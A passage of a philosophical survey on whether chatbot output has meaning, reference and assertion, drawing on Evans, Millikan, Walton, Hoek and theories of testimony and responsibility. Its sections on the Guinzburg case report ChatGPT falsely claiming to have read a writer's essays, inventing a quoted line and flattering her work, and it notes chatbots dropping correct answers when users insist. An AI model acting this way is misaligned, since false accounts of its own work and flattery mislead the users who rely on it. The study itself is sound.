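Grindrod takes a middle position based on the work of the British philosopher Gareth Evans. For Evans, a name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers can add to the practice because they deal with the bearer directly. Consumers rely on what others have passed on, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the fullest sense. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of names but never producers.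 They store the associated information, rephrase it and expand on it. Some can also classify the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" as those of a person, a place and an organisation.

This explains why a chatbot might refer to Madrid while depending entirely on people who have been there. The claim that models are never producers fits text-only systems best, since a model that receives pictures from a camera is more directly connected to what it describes. Evans also required speakers to show that they intend to take part in a naming practice, mainly to settle which practice they are using when several people share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement. For such cases, he points to the philosopher Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can determine what a name referred to.

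Grindrod also discusses a theory by the American philosopher Ruth Millikan that covers more than names. Millikan holds that words and grammatical forms survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. On Grindrod's reading, an occurrence of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why it appeared. The function doesn't help to explain the ants' trail, but it does help to explain a chatbot's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people have found the word useful. Grindrod admits that this happens in a "quite particular, non-human way".

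### Public convention

In Millikan's theory, a word's meaning depends on its place in a shared practice, not on the state of mind behind each use. Stone and Stojnić reach a similar conclusion from linguistics and call meaning a "low bar". They hold that text has meaning if it consists of conventional forms with the right causal history and is coherent as discourse. They use their account of lexical selection to argue that chatbots produce English words, and that those words therefore have their ordinary meanings.

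They support this with a human example. Dr. X wants the nurse to give Mary her medication at 6 p.m. His watch says four o'clock, so he points at Room 9, where he thinks Mary is, and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at 7 p.m. and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The doctor's words meant that Jane should have it at seven, although he did not intend this.

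The example shows that public facts can override part of what a speaker intends, but not that words can have meaning without any intention, because Dr. X did intend to speak English and to refer to the patient in the room he was pointing at. In a companion example, Dr. X accidentally sends the nurse a text meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a medical test. Stone and Stojnić say that the nurse again followed instructions, but in this case one could equally say that the nurse misunderstood a message about school.

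A chess computer is a better example for their purposes. It does not intend to follow the rules of chess, but its programmers gave it calculations that produce legal moves, and we are entitled to treat its outputs as moves. Stone and Stojnić think that a chatbot likewise needs only to conform to linguistic conventions, without taking part in them as people do. But a chatbot conforms because it was trained on human writing, not because a programmer wrote in the rules. The conventional account therefore needs something like copying to explain why the chatbot's conformity to English is not just luck.

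Green sets a similar standard, using a term from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. To perform a phatic act is to produce words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Suppose Green says "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb but not what the sentence means. He has performed a phatic act, and he may even have said something true without knowing what it was. If dust settles in the shape of the same sentence, there is no phatic act and there are no words. Green argues that language models are sensitive to grammar and so produce real words with their ordinary meanings, and that this is as true of "is" and "democracy" as of "Peano". But a critic could say that Green's Swahili words have meaning because he intends to speak Swahili, even though he does not understand them.

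Pronouns are a harder test for any conventional account, because their reference changes from one use to the next. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the second event is a result of the first, but Stanley if the sentence draws a parallel between the two events. As evidence for such rules, they cite a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers can easily guess that the speaker means Thatcher, yet they feel that the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. If "her" referred to whomever the speaker had in mind, the sentence should sound fine.

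This is good evidence that intentions cannot make a sentence mean just anything. But it leaves open what decides between the result and parallel structures in the sentence about Phil. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence as ambiguous between the two, each of which fixes the reference of "him". If a chatbot outputs the sentence, something must still select one of the structures. The rest of the conversation will often do so. When it does not, Stone and Stojnić could say that the output is ambiguous.

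### Can a meaningless claim be false?

Stone and Stojnić's other main argument is that critics of chatbots need the output to mean something. Their example is a conversation the writer Amanda Guinzburg published as screenshots in June 2025. Guinzburg wanted help choosing essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT generated text stating that it would judge them by reading them, as an editor would. She sent a link to an essay, which the output described as "a stunning piece". Later she asked whether it was really reading her work, since it had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram. The response included "I am actually reading them—every word", along with praise for a line about Instagram that she had never written.

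When Guinzburg pointed this out, ChatGPT output an apology stating that it had been unable to retrieve an essay from the website Substack but could usually read those on Medium, another site. In fact, it had not read the Medium essays either.

Stone and Stojnić argue that critics can call machine output false or unjustified only if it has meaning. "I am actually reading them" can be false only if it makes a claim, and the praise can be unjustified only if it is about her essays. Baggio and Murphy share this concern, although they are otherwise sceptical about reference in language models. They say that if "Peano" in a machine-written biography does not refer to anyone, we cannot call the biography's false statements false, and readers with competing interpretations are left to judge its truth.

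Sceptics such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye can apply their usual rewording and call "I am actually reading them" false on its most natural interpretation. Any competent reader of English would have taken the string as a claim that ChatGPT was reading the essays, and ChatGPT had not retrieved them. Sceptics can therefore still say that the string did not match the facts, that Guinzburg was harmed and that the developer is responsible for a product that misleads people. They can handle the invented quotation even more easily, since checking whether a string occurs in an essay only requires comparing the shapes of the characters.

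The same applies to the flattery. A reader would take "a stunning piece" as an informed opinion about the essay, but it was not based on any reading of the essay. The sceptic can also explain why the later apology conflicts with the earlier assurance, because no natural interpretation makes both true.

Stone and Stojnić warn that such restatements could lead to the conclusion that all meaning, including that of human speech, depends on the interpreter. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can avoid that conclusion, because they hold that human speakers have the intentions that chatbots lack. The restatement also doesn't let readers decide for themselves what is true, because English and the context of the conversation rule out nearly every interpretation of "I am actually reading them" except one.

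The argument from criticism also proves too much. Suppose an ant's trail happened to spell "I have read your essays". We could point out that it would be false if read as an English statement by the ant. This would not show that the trail meant anything. Critics of a chatbot need to know what its sentences mean in English, but can know this without deciding whether the output itself has that meaning.

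To say which interpretation is natural, the sceptics Hattiangadi and Schoubye must rely on English conventions and the earlier conversation. These are largely the same things that, according to Stone and Stojnić, give the text its meaning, so the two sides would mark the same outputs as mistakes. They still disagree about the report "ChatGPT said that it had read the essays". Stone and Stojnić can accept that the output had this content, although they leave open whether ChatGPT itself said or asserted it. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the report is at best shorthand for how the output reads.

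Stone and Stojnić also imagine three systems that might have produced Guinzburg's conversation: a hidden crowd of human workers, a program that stitches together passages from existing texts, and a neural network. The user would see the same words in each case, and Stone and Stojnić argue that a critic should judge them by the same standard. This seems right for judging whether the words are accurate, but it does not follow that blame should be judged the same way, since the human workers would have been lying.

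### Which source covers which machine

The table compares how far each source could give different outputs their meaning.

| Output | Design | Copying | Chains of reference | Public convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat's "The temperature is 70.3 F" | yes | only the wording its makers chose | no | yes |
| A weather forecast | yes | only the phrases its designers supplied | place names | yes |
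| "Message for SAMUEL" | yes | the wording and the customer's name | the name, through the customer's form | yes |
| A photocopied page | not needed | yes | names on the page | yes |
| The random program's "I am a janitor" | no | at most the single words | no | doubtful |
| A chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" | only a general purpose | yes, if new sentences can inherit meaning | "Madrid" and "Spain" | yes |
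| A chatbot's "Marion Starlight" | only a general purpose | the description but not the name | not for the new name | yes, if the description fixes the reference |
| An ant's trail | no | no | no | no |

Design best explains the meaning of output from machines whose makers decided what each phrase is for. It also applies to a chatbot's answer when a company has instructed the chatbot to give exactly that sentence. Convention and copying together best account for the ordinary answer about Madrid. English conventions determine what the sentence means, and training on human writing explains why the chatbot's output follows those conventions, whereas the ant's trail matches them only by accident. Anyone who insists that every meaningful string needs an intention behind it will reject this explanation, but must then explain why a page that blows into a broken photocopier comes out with its meaning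 intact while a chatbot's sentence about Madrid has none.

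## Make-believe speakers

Anyone who thinks that chatbot output is meaningless still has to explain why people read it as English and learn from it. If a user asks the voice assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou", the user has learned something. Mallory accepts the arguments that such output means nothing, but he thinks an adequate theory must allow for this learning and fit how people behave with chatbots. His answer is fictionalism, the view that the output has no literal meaning but users make believe that it comes from a speaker who means something by it. Users need not believe anything false to do this, just as a child can play with a doll without thinking that it is a baby.

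### Props

The idea comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. For Walton, something is fictional if the players of a game of make-believe should imagine it. When children decide that the floor is lava, they should imagine lava and keep off the carpet. Walton uses the word "props" for the real objects that determine what players should imagine. In Mallory's example, if an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, whatever the banana farmer intended.

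Text can be a prop too. Walton describes cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story beginning "Once upon a time there were three bears". Readers who know that nobody wrote it can still laugh, cry or feel the suspense. Mallory likewise treats a chatbot's output as a prop that directs users to imagine a character saying something.

Readers learn nothing about real bears from the story in the rock. But people also use make-believe to learn about the prop itself. When someone says that the town of Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Walton calls this prop-oriented make-believe.

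Mallory's simplest machine example is the pocket calculator. A calculator doesn't know Arabic numerals, yet the philosopher Ernest Sosa describes people as asking calculators questions and calculators as answering them. Mallory thinks this is a sensible way to talk within a game of make-believe. The player's question affects how they should read the marks on the display. For example, someone who wants to know which words a calculator can spell upside down will read the marks as letters.

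People learn sums from this game because the calculator's answers are reliably correct. Friends can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but nothing makes the board's messages match the facts. So the pretence explains how users interpret a machine's output, but their reasons for trusting it have to come from the machine's data and design.

### ELIZA and the secretary

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could play DOCTOR, a parody of a psychotherapist. The program matched simple patterns in what the user typed and turned them into prompts such as "how does that make you feel?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with DOCTOR she asked him to leave the room.

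Weizenbaum concluded that even short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit such systems with abilities they lack is now called the ELIZA effect.

Mallory doubts that the secretary was deluded. If she had believed that the program was intelligent, she should have believed that she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might also have worried about switching the computer off at night. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies and would rather not have a colleague watching. He acknowledges that, unlike Weizenbaum, he was not there.

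The story could also have a simpler explanation: people want privacy when they write in a diary, and they neither believe nor pretend that the diary is listening. The story is therefore weak evidence for either reading, although Mallory is right that strong feelings about a program do not prove that a person has a false belief about it.

### How a false report can inform

According to Mallory, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because it is true only within a game of make-believe. But someone who says it to a friend is talking about the film, not the game. Mallory uses a theory of non-literal speech to explain how the friend learns something true.

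Hoek (2018), in *Conversational Exculpature*, explains how listeners subtract something from what a speaker literally says. His main example is "Ellen wore the same type of hat as Sherlock Holmes". Taken literally, this requires Holmes to exist and own a hat. Listeners know that the speaker believes no such thing, and they learn that Ellen wore a deerstalker. Hoek's explanation has four parts:

- *p*, the literal claim: Ellen wore the same type of hat as Holmes.
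- *q*, a supposition that the speaker adopts for convenience: the Holmes stories are true, and in them he wears a deerstalker.
- *S*, the question under discussion: what did Ellen wear?
- *r*, the message: Ellen wore a deerstalker.

The message is r = S(p↾q). The symbol ↾ restricts *p* to the possible situations in which *q* is true, where *p* is true exactly when Ellen wears a deerstalker. The question *S* extends this result to situations without Holmes, such as the real one, by assigning the same truth value wherever Ellen's outfit is the same.

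For this to work, the message must be only about the question and agree with the literal claim wherever the supposition holds. The supposition must also leave every answer to the question open. Without the question, listeners could not identify the message, because other claims would fit too. For example, "Either Ellen wore a deerstalker or Mrs Hudson does not live on Baker Street" also agrees with the literal claim wherever the stories are true, but it is partly about Mrs Hudson.

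In the case of Siri, Mallory says that the supposition is that the make-believe is literally true, and that the question is when the film is on. This is not quite enough for Hoek's method, because a real speaker can be wrong about a film. The supposition must also include Siri's having the time right. A reporter who distrusts Siri is answering a different question and needs a different supposition. Both versions meet Hoek's conditions:

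| | When is the film on? | What was Siri's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Supposition | Siri is a speaker who has given the right time. | Siri is a speaker who says whatever the output would mean in English. |
| Message | The film is on at 8pm. | The output reads, in English, as a statement that the film is on at 8pm. |

The message on the right can be true even if the film starts at nine.

Hoek's theory also deals well with denials. If Siri never literally says anything, then "Siri didn't say that the film is on at 8pm" is literally true whatever Siri's output was. Yet anyone who said this after Siri gave 8pm as the time would be misreporting the answer. On Hoek's account, the message of a denial is the negation of the message of the sentence it denies, so the report's message is false. Some other theories hold that listeners keep only the relevant consequences of the literal claim. They cannot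 explain the mistake, because a denial that is literally true whatever the output was implies nothing about the output.

When people are discussing whether Siri can speak, listeners can no longer subtract the supposition that it is a speaker, because that supposition settles the question. On Mallory's view, a report of what Siri said that is harmless outside a cinema would be simply false in that discussion.

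People can also leave out the source. Hoek points out that we often describe a representation as if it were accurate. Someone looking at Raphael's *Girl with a Unicorn* may say that Maddalena has a baby unicorn on her lap, meaning only that the painting shows one. A person reading out a chatbot's answer may likewise say "The film is on at 8pm" to convey what is on the screen. That avoids calling the chatbot a speaker, but a listener may think the person reading is vouching for the time.

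Some output is of little use once listeners set aside the make-believe speaker. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) considers extending Mallory's approach to a "quasi-apology", which users make believe is an apology. If a chatbot outputs an apology for giving the wrong film time, the user still learns that the earlier answer was wrong, but a user who wanted someone to be sorry gets that only in the make-believe.

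### Why pretending pays

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also hold that the output is meaningless and that readers who give it ersatz meaning pretend a competent speaker produced it. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", nothing on their view settles the sense of "bat". But a reader who wants to learn something should take it to mean the animal, since only the animal is relevant to the question and the other reading makes the sentence obviously false.

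Their principle is to choose the interpretation that is expected to benefit the reader's knowledge most. A reader who chose the sports equipment would have made a bad bet, but would not have misunderstood the output, since there was nothing to understand. Walton's theory, however, implies that this reader would be imagining the wrong thing, because games have rules about what their props make fictional. Mallory's version therefore fits better with the ordinary thought that people can misread a chatbot's answer.

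Pretending that a rational, cooperative speaker wrote a chatbot's output is useful because training on human writing makes the output depend, imperfectly, on what people have found out. The same pretence would not normally be useful if the text were an ant's trail. Supporters of the copying account use this dependence to explain how the output gets a literal meaning. A sceptic can deny that the dependence makes the output meaningful, but still needs it to explain why the pretence is useful.

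### Better props or better speakers?

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that fictionalism doesn't account for the differences between chatbots and calculators. Mallory compares progress in chatbots to progress in computer games, where modern characters have expressive faces but are no more real than Pac-Man. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as appearance, because a chatbot can defend a claim when a user challenges it, give reasons for it and take it back. They would place chatbots partway towards making assertions, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today, and they find fictionalism unattractive as an account of toddlers.

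The comparison with toddlers does not settle much, because a toddler presumably wants to tell her parent about the zoo, and part of the dispute is whether chatbots have any such aim. Fictionalists can also accept that the machines differ in substance, just as a flight simulator looks and works more like an aircraft than a cardboard cockpit does, even though neither can fly.

Williams and Bayne also question Mallory's comparison between talking to chatbots and using scientific models, which some philosophers treat as props in games of make-believe. They argue that if all scientific theories are fictional in the same sense, there is no longer a clear contrast between fictional speakers and literal ones. But modelling seems to preserve the contrast, since an astronomer can treat a planet as a point while knowing that it is literally a large sphere.

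Their objection does show that fictionalists need to say when pretend speech would become real. Mallory limits his 2023 theory to the chatbots of the time and allows that later systems might have intentions. If some of today's agents have them, a user could be talking to a real speaker while thinking it is only a game.

### Users who are not pretending

Mallory admits that some people are simply mistaken, such as someone who argues with a Twitter bot thinking it is a person. He argues that for most users, pretence is a more plausible explanation than mass delusion. But many people who use a calculator probably neither believe nor imagine that it is talking to them, and just read the number.

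Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that someone who finds the ant's trail would automatically give it a meaning. An automatic reaction doesn't seem like pretence, since people can normally stop pretending when they choose, whereas a fluent reader cannot look at "Madrid" and see only shapes. Their better evidence of pretence is that the finder, if pressed, would readily agree that the trail itself means nothing. By contrast, according to Stone and Stojnić, most ordinary chatbot users and AI engineers think it obvious that Claude's sentence about Madrid has its usual meaning. If so, they may be pretending that there is a speaker, but not that the words mean something.

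Amanda Guinzburg, the writer whose essays ChatGPT had not retrieved, is a harder case for fictionalists. In the game, a careful reader was studying every word of her work. Guinzburg wanted real advice and could not tell from the output that this reader existed only in the game. If the system is reliable, a user can safely rely on a film time in real life, but perhaps not on a chatbot's description of its own reading. Fictionalism adequately describes her mistake as taking a fictional truth for a real one, but it gives a user in her position no way to avoid it.

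### Human slips

Sceptics can answer Stone and Stojnić's worry about human speech by pointing to speakers' intentions, but this is harder to do for slips of the tongue.

When the trivia contestant says "Rats belong to the family felidae", their concept of a cat leads them to say "rats". Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat such a link as an implicit intention, but the result is unbelievable whether or not the link fixes the meaning. If it does, "rats" means cats and the answer is correct. If it doesn't, the answer has only ersatz meaning, and a judge who marks it wrong is pretending that the contestant's words expressed a false claim.

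They could reply that the contestant has a general intention to speak English, and that English conventions determine what the words mean. That would explain why the answer is false. But it would also mean that a word can have its ordinary meaning without a specific intention behind it, so their case against chatbots would depend much more on showing that chatbots lack even the general intention.

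### Is "Siri says" false?

Mallory calls the report about the film false because he thinks the speaker exists only in the make-believe. But the English verb "say" does not require a speaker. People can report that a sign says the park is closed without imagining a person saying it. Other verbs work the same way. Stone and Stojnić mention "the test found", which people use for mechanical processes without imagining that anyone searched.

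Mallory could reply that the report about Siri fails because Siri's words, unlike the sign's, have no meaning. This is a better argument, but the film is a poor example for it. Mallory notes that many such systems retrieve their answers from a database or use answers that a programmer wrote. If Siri's answer came from a cinema's listings, it should keep its meaning, just as a photocopy of the listings would. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" would then be literally true, in the same undemanding sense as the report about the sign.

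Whether we need make-believe to report a chatbot's new sentence depends on whether its words inherit their meaning from human writing. If they do, "ChatGPT said that the film is on at 8pm" can be true without any pretence. Make-believe is more useful for understanding output such as "I loved that film". The words can have their ordinary English meaning while the reader pretends that someone went to the cinema and enjoyed the film.

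## Assertion and testimony

A sentence can have its ordinary meaning without anyone asserting it. In an example from Williams and Bayne, someone says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone, without telling anyone about Chad. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, mention a sleeper who mumbles "I promise to visit you" and promises nothing. So even if "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means the same in Claude's output as anywhere else, Claude may not have asserted it.

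Speech acts are things people do with words, such as stating, promising, warning or apologising. Assertion is one kind, and philosophers define it in at least four ways. A teacher who tells a class that Madrid is the capital of Spain meets all four definitions, because the teacher believes it, intends the class to learn it, knows it and takes responsibility for it. Each definition raises a different difficulty when applied to Claude.

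### Four accounts of assertion

On one account, to assert something is to express a belief. Liars assert things they do not believe, so defenders of this account usually require only that the speaker be capable of belief. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that gathers information, draws conclusions and prints them. He thought the word "assertions" needed heavy scare quotes when applied to its output, because the machine's internal state led directly to the printout. If the printout did not match that state, the machine would have broken down, whereas a person can decide to say something they do not believe.

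Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, replies that a machine can be insincere by design. Suppose a coffee retailer pays the makers of a navigation system to send drivers past its shops. The system then misstates the fastest route, even though it is working as designed. But the retailer and the engineers chose to mislead the drivers, so the example does not show the system making the kind of choice Bernard Williams had in mind.

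Experiments on what happens inside language models are more relevant to whether the models have beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found internal activity in two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. If a similar state led Claude to output "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the output would express something at least partly like a belief.

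Grice's theory of meaning suggests a more demanding account, under which asserting that Madrid is the capital requires a communicative intention. Williams and Bayne (2024) describe language models' reasoning about other minds as brittle at best, but add that adults in conversation often rely on cruder shortcuts instead. If the account excludes much adult talk as well as the two-year-old who says "want", it is a weak reason for excluding Claude in particular.

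Other philosophers define assertion by the rule that governs it. Timothy Williamson's well-known version is that people should assert only what they know, while rival versions require belief, justification or truth. A guess breaks Williamson's rule but can still be an assertion, so Claude's false answers do not show that it never asserts anything. On this view, whether Claude makes assertions depends on whether the rule applies to it, as it presumably does not apply to a parrot.

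Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that others must be able to sanction it. They think that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, but that one tuned for correctness may meet it. According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for sanctions:

- Listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility.
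- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of Claude's record, and training on human ratings arguably makes a chatbot sensitive to people's judgements. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the last condition because they have no interests, so nothing is good or bad for them. To show why this condition matters, they describe a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself, so it meets the first two conditions, but it does not seem to assert anything.

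Finally, asserting something may mean taking on a commitment. Green and Michel say that someone who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania commits herself to its truth. Others can accuse her of error if it is false, and of something worse if she lied. Claude behaves to some extent as if it had such a commitment. It can give evidence that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and if it has output "Barcelona", it can withdraw the answer when a user corrects it. But chatbots sometimes also withdraw correct answers because a user insists, which fits poorly with a commitment to their truth.

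### Signals and partial assertions

Green and Michel say that machines can "verbally signal" information even if they have no beliefs or intentions. Biologists call a trait a signal if natural selection has shaped it to convey information, as with the bright skin of a toxic tree frog. A harmless mutant with the same skin still signals that it is toxic, so a signal can be false. Engineers can also design things to signal. If they design a machine to convey the information in its sentences, it verbally signals that information whenever it produces a statement. So Claude signals that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it states this, if its developers designed it to inform people.

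A speech act requires more than meaningful output. Green and Michel imagine a German municipality whose Traffic I system photographs speeding cars and sends the drivers letters demanding 50 euros. They doubt that it asserts anything, because it has goals only in the sense that a robot vacuum cleaner does. The municipality then replaces it with RobotCops, which patrol the hard shoulder, predict accidents from ten years of traffic data, and ask drivers why they were speeding before choosing between a warning and a fine. Green and Michel think the best explanation of this behaviour would include beliefs and objectives, and they conclude that a RobotCop could make assertions on behalf of the police without having the intentions Grice requires of a speaker.

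Their formal argument needs a small repair. One premise implies that any machine that signals on an organisation's behalf, within the limits of that organisation's commitments, performs speech acts with objectives of its own. This would include Traffic I, which they say lacks objectives. Restricting the premise to machines that have objectives fixes the problem, but then the argument cannot establish which machines have them. In 2022 they claimed only that such machines were technologically possible. Today's agents are much closer to the RobotCops than to Traffic I.

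Williams and Bayne discuss the bolder thesis that some chatbot output already is assertion. They point to chatbots' ability to defend and retract claims, and to the different things chatbots seem to do with words, such as asking, warning, recommending and playing. People complain when a chatbot "hallucinates", that is, presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it writes false sentences in a short story they asked for. In complaining, they assume that chatbots sometimes present things as fact.

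They also take four objections seriously. Chatbots may not understand their words, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to represent what their audience thinks, and may not stand in the right relation to the rules of assertion. They reply that chatbots have many of these features in part. For example, a blind person can partly understand "red" by knowing how it relates to other words, and a text-only model might do the same. They cite internal states that represent tasks, such as naming a country's capital, as possible evidence of something like intentions. Researchers could start or stop the task by altering these states.

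Williams and Bayne therefore call chatbots "proto-asserters", which, like toddlers, are on the way to full assertion. The self-cleaning thermometer does not qualify, because it cannot explain its readings or switch from stating to asking. Green and Michel had already questioned whether anything can be a speech act "in part", since a person has either made a bet or not. The two views are compatible if abilities come in degrees but individual acts do not. Williams and Bayne would then still need to say whether Claude, with its partial abilities, has asserted that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

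### Assertion as cooperation

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) treats assertion as a particular way of passing on knowledge. In the best cases, the speaker considers what the listener wants to find out and tries to get it right for them. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that current language models lack it.

The argument depends on fairness. If two people pursue an inquiry together and one has discursive respect for the other, the other ought to return it. A person who walks away while someone is in mid-sentence owes them an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that chatbots have no discursive respect for users, since otherwise users would have to return it. Because assertion in this sense requires the ability to cooperate respectfully,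 current models cannot assert.

Another explanation of why the user owes the chatbot nothing is that discursive respect between them may go only one way, from chatbot to user. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to give proper weight to the other party's conversational goal and act accordingly. A system could have this disposition even if a user could not harm it or treat it unfairly by closing the tab. Almotahari accepts that such respect can go one way when an adult talks to a very young child or a pet.

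Almotahari also cites the claim that developers train models to produce plausible text without regard to its truth. This describes training to predict text better than it describes later tuning for correctness. The evidence that chatbots do not care whether they get things right is therefore stronger for some systems than others.

### Speaking on someone's behalf

If an assertion creates a public commitment, someone has to hold it. Bender asks who or what is accountable for a machine's utterances. In March 2020 Bender searched Google for an "urgent care nurse line" to help an older relative. Google displayed an extract about a telephone service without the context that would have shown it was the wrong one, and Bender wasted time on hold. Bender divides the commitment between the health provider, which was answerable for the text in its full context, and Google, which had presented the extract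 as an answer to the search. An ordinary chatbot answer may not be an extract from any original text, and Bender asks which person or organisation would want to be accountable for content they do not control.

Nickel proposes separating the source of the words from the party responsible for them. A route planner can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no one has ever considered, including a warning about a roundabout after step 110. The content comes from the system in a way that a reading does not come from a thermometer, because the thermometer's designer can predict the reading from the temperature. But Nickel thinks it is absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, so responsibility lies with a person, a company or nobody.

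A system can be a proxy speaker when a person or company is responsible for its output. Nickel compares it to an eight-year-old, Lisa, whose father Bart sends her to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and does the talking, but Bart is responsible for the purchase. In more serious matters, people may dispute who is responsible. If an airline's ticketing system agrees to an outdated low fare, the airline might claim that the agreement did not reflect the airline's intentions. Nickel suggests that the law can prevent such evasions by assigning responsibility in advance.

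Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this account for many transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology. But Löhr also imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner and wrongly tells them that the sun is shining. A person who says this owes the listener the truth. According to Löhr, Amazon has no such obligation to Alexa's owner, because it sold a system that has to learn from its mistakes, and nobody at Amazon controlled or could have predicted the sentence. Amazon is responsible if the product is defective, but not for each sentence it produces. Since Alexa does not seem able to take responsibility either, Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap".

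The gap exists even if a machine learns nothing after it is sold, since normally nobody at Anthropic approves Claude's answer about Madrid before a user reads it. A company could close the gap by endorsing everything its chatbot outputs, as the police do with the RobotCops, but few companies would want to do so for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. A court may still order a company to pay for the harm a false answer causes, but that does not show that the company asserted the answer.

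Williams and Bayne borrow a further objection from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads from a script only transmits someone else's assertion, but a chatbot seems to do more than that. A spokesperson who answers questions freely makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, so she needs the beliefs and other abilities that the proxy account was meant to make unnecessary.

Löhr concludes that we must either extend responsibility to chatbots or accept that they do not speak. Löhr prefers the first option and says the second would leave us with no language for what chatbots do. But the second is less drastic than Löhr suggests, because English speakers already report what signs say, and Green and Michel's notion of verbal signalling covers false output. If Alexa only signalled, falsely, that the sun was shining, its error is like a wrong reading on a barometer. Amazon may have sold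 a poor instrument, but nobody has broken a commitment to the owner.

### Promises and apologies

Promising is harder for a machine than stating a fact, because a promise is supposed to create an obligation, whereas Madrid is the capital of Spain whether or not anyone says so. In one of Löhr's examples, Alexa gives a user in Amsterdam the starting time of a film in Hong Kong, then outputs "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." A person who said this would be obliged to take more care.

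Suppose Alexa's software then stores the user's location and always gives the right time. The user can rely on this, but that alone does not make it a kept promise, since a clock is also reliable and has no obligation to anyone. If Amazon has authorised Alexa to promise refunds, the proxy account explains the promise, because Amazon owes the money and can pay it. Amazon could also correct the time zone, but it did not promise the user that it would.

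Apologies require still more. *Chatbot apologies* contrasts a bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay" with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve features of this ideal, including that the person apologising is responsible for the wrong, accepts the moral principle that makes it wrong, feels regret and promises not to do it again. Few human apologies have all twelve, so a chatbot's failure to match the ideal does not settle whether it can apologise.

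A better test is whether the apology responds to an actual wrong. In October 2024 the paper's researchers began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them $130. They did not say what the answer was about. Copilot output "I'm really sorry to hear that", offered sympathy and asked for the topic. The words are more personal than the bank's, but Copilot did not yet have the details to check whether it had made a mistake. A person who apologised this way for every complaint might be polite, but would not be taking responsibility for anything in particular.

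*Chatbot apologies* concludes that chatbots can give at most rote apologies like the bank's, because they lack attitudes about themselves and the moral agency needed to repair a relationship. Being able to make assertions would give them neither. Green and Michel similarly doubt that machines can apologise sincerely, because a sincere apology requires regret or remorse, and a machine that feels nothing has neither. Such a machine might still be able to apologise insincerely, since a child who says sorry under orders has apologised in a sense. The lack of moral agency is therefore a stronger objection than the lack of feeling.

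A company can apologise for its chatbot because it is responsible for the product and can correct it. Löhr expects such an apology after racist output. Better chatbots might also produce more useful apologies, from which users would learn something even if nobody was sorry. *Chatbot apologies* suggests that they could decline to apologise for correct answers, match their expressions of remorse to the seriousness of the error, and give credible signs that it will not recur.

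### Taking a machine's word

Testimony is telling people something so that they can take one's word for it. Some critics object to publishing machine-written text as if a person had written it, because readers would be treating it as testimony when nobody has testified. One might reply that if two texts are identical, it cannot matter how they came about. On this view, the text "screens off" the thought behind it, which means that a reader who has the text learns nothing more from knowing its origin. For any claim *q* that the reader cares about:

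P(*q* | text, origin) = P(*q* | text)

A sentence from a machine is often weaker evidence than the same sentence from a person. If a friend writes "I loved that film", the reader has some reason to think they may enjoy it too. The same sentence from a chatbot that has not seen the film is much weaker evidence. Critics add that readers want more than a probability from an author. They want someone who stakes a reputation on the claim, can explain how they reached it and may change their mind as they learn more. People also tend to admit ignorance about unfamiliar subjects, such as seventeenth-century Spain, more readily than language models do.

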